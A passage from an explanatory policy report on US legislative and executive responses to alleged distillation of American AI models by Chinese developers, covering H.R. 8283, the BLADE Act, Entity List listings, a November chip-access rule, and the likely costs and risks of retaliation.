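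Supporters of stronger measures also argue that distillation weakens export controls on chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the House bill, calls distillation a loophole that lets China get around those controls by copying American models instead of training its own. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power in the United States and 14% in China. That lead matters less if a Chinese developer can use text from an American model to achieve what would otherwise take months on scarce chips. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that distillers could follow American companies while spending 5 to 10% as much, but gave no source for the estimate.

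Distillation can save computing power, but it can't fully replace chips, because a developer still has to train the student and run it for customers. A US official said in February that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Just Security. If so, DeepSeek still needed advanced chips despite any distillation. The US government has also weakened the export controls itself. In January 2026, it began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

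### Naming and listing under existing powers

To name a company fairly, an accuser needs evidence linking it to both the accounts and the training. The US government first named companies privately. According to Just Security, the State Department's April warnings to other governments reportedly named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and the department also sent a formal message to Beijing. The government named companies publicly only in July and September. An accuser loses little by naming a company, and a correction rarely reaches everyone who heard the accusation, so a government should check the details first.

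Naming a company can still have consequences. The Chinese regulator's inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot, which followed Anthropic's September post, is among the most serious known so far for either company.

The Commerce Department can go further by putting a company on its Entity List. Exporters then need a licence to send the company goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, including advanced chips. The legal standard is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy. Just Security calls this a relatively low threshold and says the evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax appears to meet it. The evidence against Moonshot probably does, if Anthropic accurately described the matches with senior employees'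 profiles. A standard this low will sometimes let the government list the wrong company. A listed company can ask for removal, but it may have lost suppliers by then.

Zhipu's case suggests that putting a company on the Entity List has little effect on distillation. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military through AI. According to Anthropic, Zhipu was running a distillation campaign against Claude in June and July 2026. The list restricts what American companies export, but it doesn't stop someone from using a false account to send prompts to a server in the United States. The threat of being listed might deter other companies, but a company already on the list has less to lose.

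Listed companies can also set up new subsidiaries, and Just Security cites cases where they did so within weeks. A US rule that automatically extends the restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries would have closed this loophole, but Washington suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. In June the administration reportedly decided not to add DeepSeek to the list. It already had the power to do so, and the evidence may well have been sufficient, so a lack of legislation probably wasn't the obstacle.

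### What H.R. 8283 would require and allow

The House bill, H.R. 8283, would make the government investigate and report, but leave the decision to punish to officials. As the U.S. House of Representatives first published it in April, the bill sets these deadlines:

| Time after the bill becomes law | What the government must do |
|---|---|
| 180 days | Assess who has carried out attacks or supplied fraudulent accounts, how they did it, how many attacks they attempted in two years, and whether a foreign government helped |
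| 210 days | Report to Congress, publish advice on defences, and vote on additions to the Entity List |
| Every year for three years | Send Congress an updated report |
| Continuously | Look for new attacks, and run a confidential channel through which companies can report them |

The State Department would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of people and companies found to have carried out or directed an attack within the past year. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and officials took the full 180 days, the list would cover attacks since about 30 June 2026. DeepSeek's alleged campaign in July 2026 would be just recent enough to qualify, but Xiaomi's, in March and April, would be too old.

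As introduced, the bill requires an Entity List vote only on companies identified after the first assessment is complete. But the vote is due 30 days after the deadline for that assessment, so it might cover few or no companies. The drafters probably didn't intend this. *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the bill more simply as requiring a vote on the companies that the assessment identifies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill before approving it, so later versions may read differently.

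The public list is the weakest part of the bill on evidence. The bill sets no standard of proof for listing a company and no procedure for contesting a listing. Officials also can't publish a provider's confidential information without that provider's permission, so a company could be listed because of a competitor's records that it can't see. Maldonado supports the bill but wants a public summary of the evidence for each name, even when some of the sources are secret. That would be a considerable improvement, because a summary as detailed as the advisory's table would at least let outsiders notice that some of the alleged teacher models came out after the student.

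The bill would also let the president impose blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. The bill makes exceptions for food, medicine, humanitarian aid, international obligations and US intelligence work. Sanctions could apply to any company the assessments identify, including one that only supplied fraudulent accounts.

Just Security argues that sanctions should remain optional so that a president can threaten a company with them, offer to hold off if it stops, and negotiate. Mandatory sanctions, as in the Senate's BLADE Act, would remove most of the room to negotiate. But a threat works only if the company believes it, and the reported June decision on DeepSeek gives Chinese developers some reason to doubt that Washington will use the powers it has.

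### Where the bills stand

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0, but the U.S. House of Representatives has not passed it as a separate bill. The U.S. Senate referred the BLADE Act to its banking committee in August. Its best chance of passing may be as part of the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, and it often includes unrelated measures.

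The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July. *H.R. 8800*, House Republican Cloakroom's list of amendments for that debate, includes one from Bill Huizenga, the sponsor of the distillation bill, but his amendment concerns missile technology for Australia and Britain. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate banking committee, approved adding three export-control bills to the final package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The most important would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Scott also co-sponsors the BLADE Act, but these three bills are about chips.

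The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text on 8 December. It didn't mention distillation in its announcement, but the text will show whether the negotiators included any part of either bill.

### The November rule and the delayed models

The strongest measure the executive branch has taken against Chinese AI developers in recent months doesn't depend on distillation. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The companies had been renting these chips in data centres outside China, and so could use them without importing them. Since 19 November, access to large amounts of this computing power has required a licence.

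The rule doesn't require the government to show that a company distilled anything. That makes it easier to apply than sanctions, but less useful for discouraging distillation, because a company gains nothing under the rule by closing its false accounts.

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that both kinds of pressure were affecting Chinese developers. In its version of the report, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), people familiar with the companies describe two cases:

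- **Z.ai (Zhipu).** The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November but hadn't done so. One person said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai then hoped to release it by the end of the year, but the new rule could push it into 2027.
- **Moonshot.** The company usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

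The report is the best public evidence that providers' defences have had an effect. The earlier comparison of American and Chinese models found little sign that progress depended on the campaigns, but it lacked evidence like this, of a delay following tighter controls. However, the report relies on one anonymous person, who said the safeguards were only part of the cause. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November, and developers often fall behind schedule when they build a much larger model. Moonshot's forecast is only about computing power, not distillation.

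The timing helps a little. A rule that took effect on 19 November can't explain work that was already late, although older chip controls could. The two causes also affect each other, so even complete records might not separate them. Distilled data saves computing power, because the student needs fewer attempts of its own to learn a skill. Suppose a developer would need the following times to finish a model:

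| | All its computing power | Half its computing power |
|---|---|---|
| With distilled data | 3 months | 6 months |
| Without distilled data | 6 months | 12 months |

Losing either the distilled data or half the computing power alone adds three months, while losing both adds nine. The extra three months come from the combination and cannot correctly be assigned to either cause. A better test would compare similar developers that lost access to American models at different times while their computing power stayed the same.

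Moonshot's forecast that losing overseas chips would double the time between releases is some evidence against the claim that distillation is a way around chip controls. If distilled data could largely replace computing power, losing the chips wouldn't cause such a long delay. But the forecast comes from people close to a company that benefits from weaker controls, so it may be exaggerated.

### Costs to other people

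Stronger measures would also affect many organisations that have distilled nothing. Just Security favours them but accepts that industry groups have legitimate concerns about the burden on cloud providers. Once a company was listed, American cloud companies and resellers of API access would have to check whether their customers were connected to it or its subsidiaries. Blocking sanctions would go further and affect payments, hosting and licences. Just Security recommends giving businesses time to end their contracts and issuing general licences for harmless dealings.

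Companies that build on Chinese open-weight models could be in a particularly difficult position. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. If Washington imposed blocking sanctions on Moonshot, Cursor would need to know whether it could keep using weights it had already downloaded, accept an update or pay Moonshot for support. Paying would almost certainly be forbidden. The emergency-powers law behind the sanctions exempts "informational materials", but it is unclear whether that includes model weights. The Treasury Department could remove much of the risk by stating clearly that people may keep using published weights.

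Academic researchers would have similar doubts about testing a listed company's models or writing a paper with someone who works there. Maldonado wants explicit protection for research, which would help them. Just Security proposes a narrower exception, for discussions of AI safety with listed companies. Both exceptions would have little downside, since neither protects anyone who uses stolen cards or false accounts.

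The November rule has already affected companies outside both countries. The Business Times reports that data centre operators in Asia have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese demand.

Sanctions on a few companies may also fail to stop the abilities from spreading to other developers. Just Security cites research suggesting that other Chinese developers pick them up from published methods and open weights, without querying an American model. Sanctioning Moonshot wouldn't take back the weights it has already released.

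China may also retaliate. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China objected to the three chip measures in July. In September, China threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on the joint advisory. It can do little to hurt OpenAI or Anthropic, which do hardly any business there. Just Security expects it to restrict critical minerals instead, as it has done before. The United States can't separate heavy rare earths in meaningful quantities, so a dispute about AI models could hurt carmakers and defence contractors.

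To limit that risk, Just Security recommends basing each measure on documented conduct and telling the company what it must do to have the measure lifted. A company accused of distillation could, for example, let an independent auditor check its training data and confirm that it had closed its false accounts. The audit would also produce much better evidence than either side has published so far.
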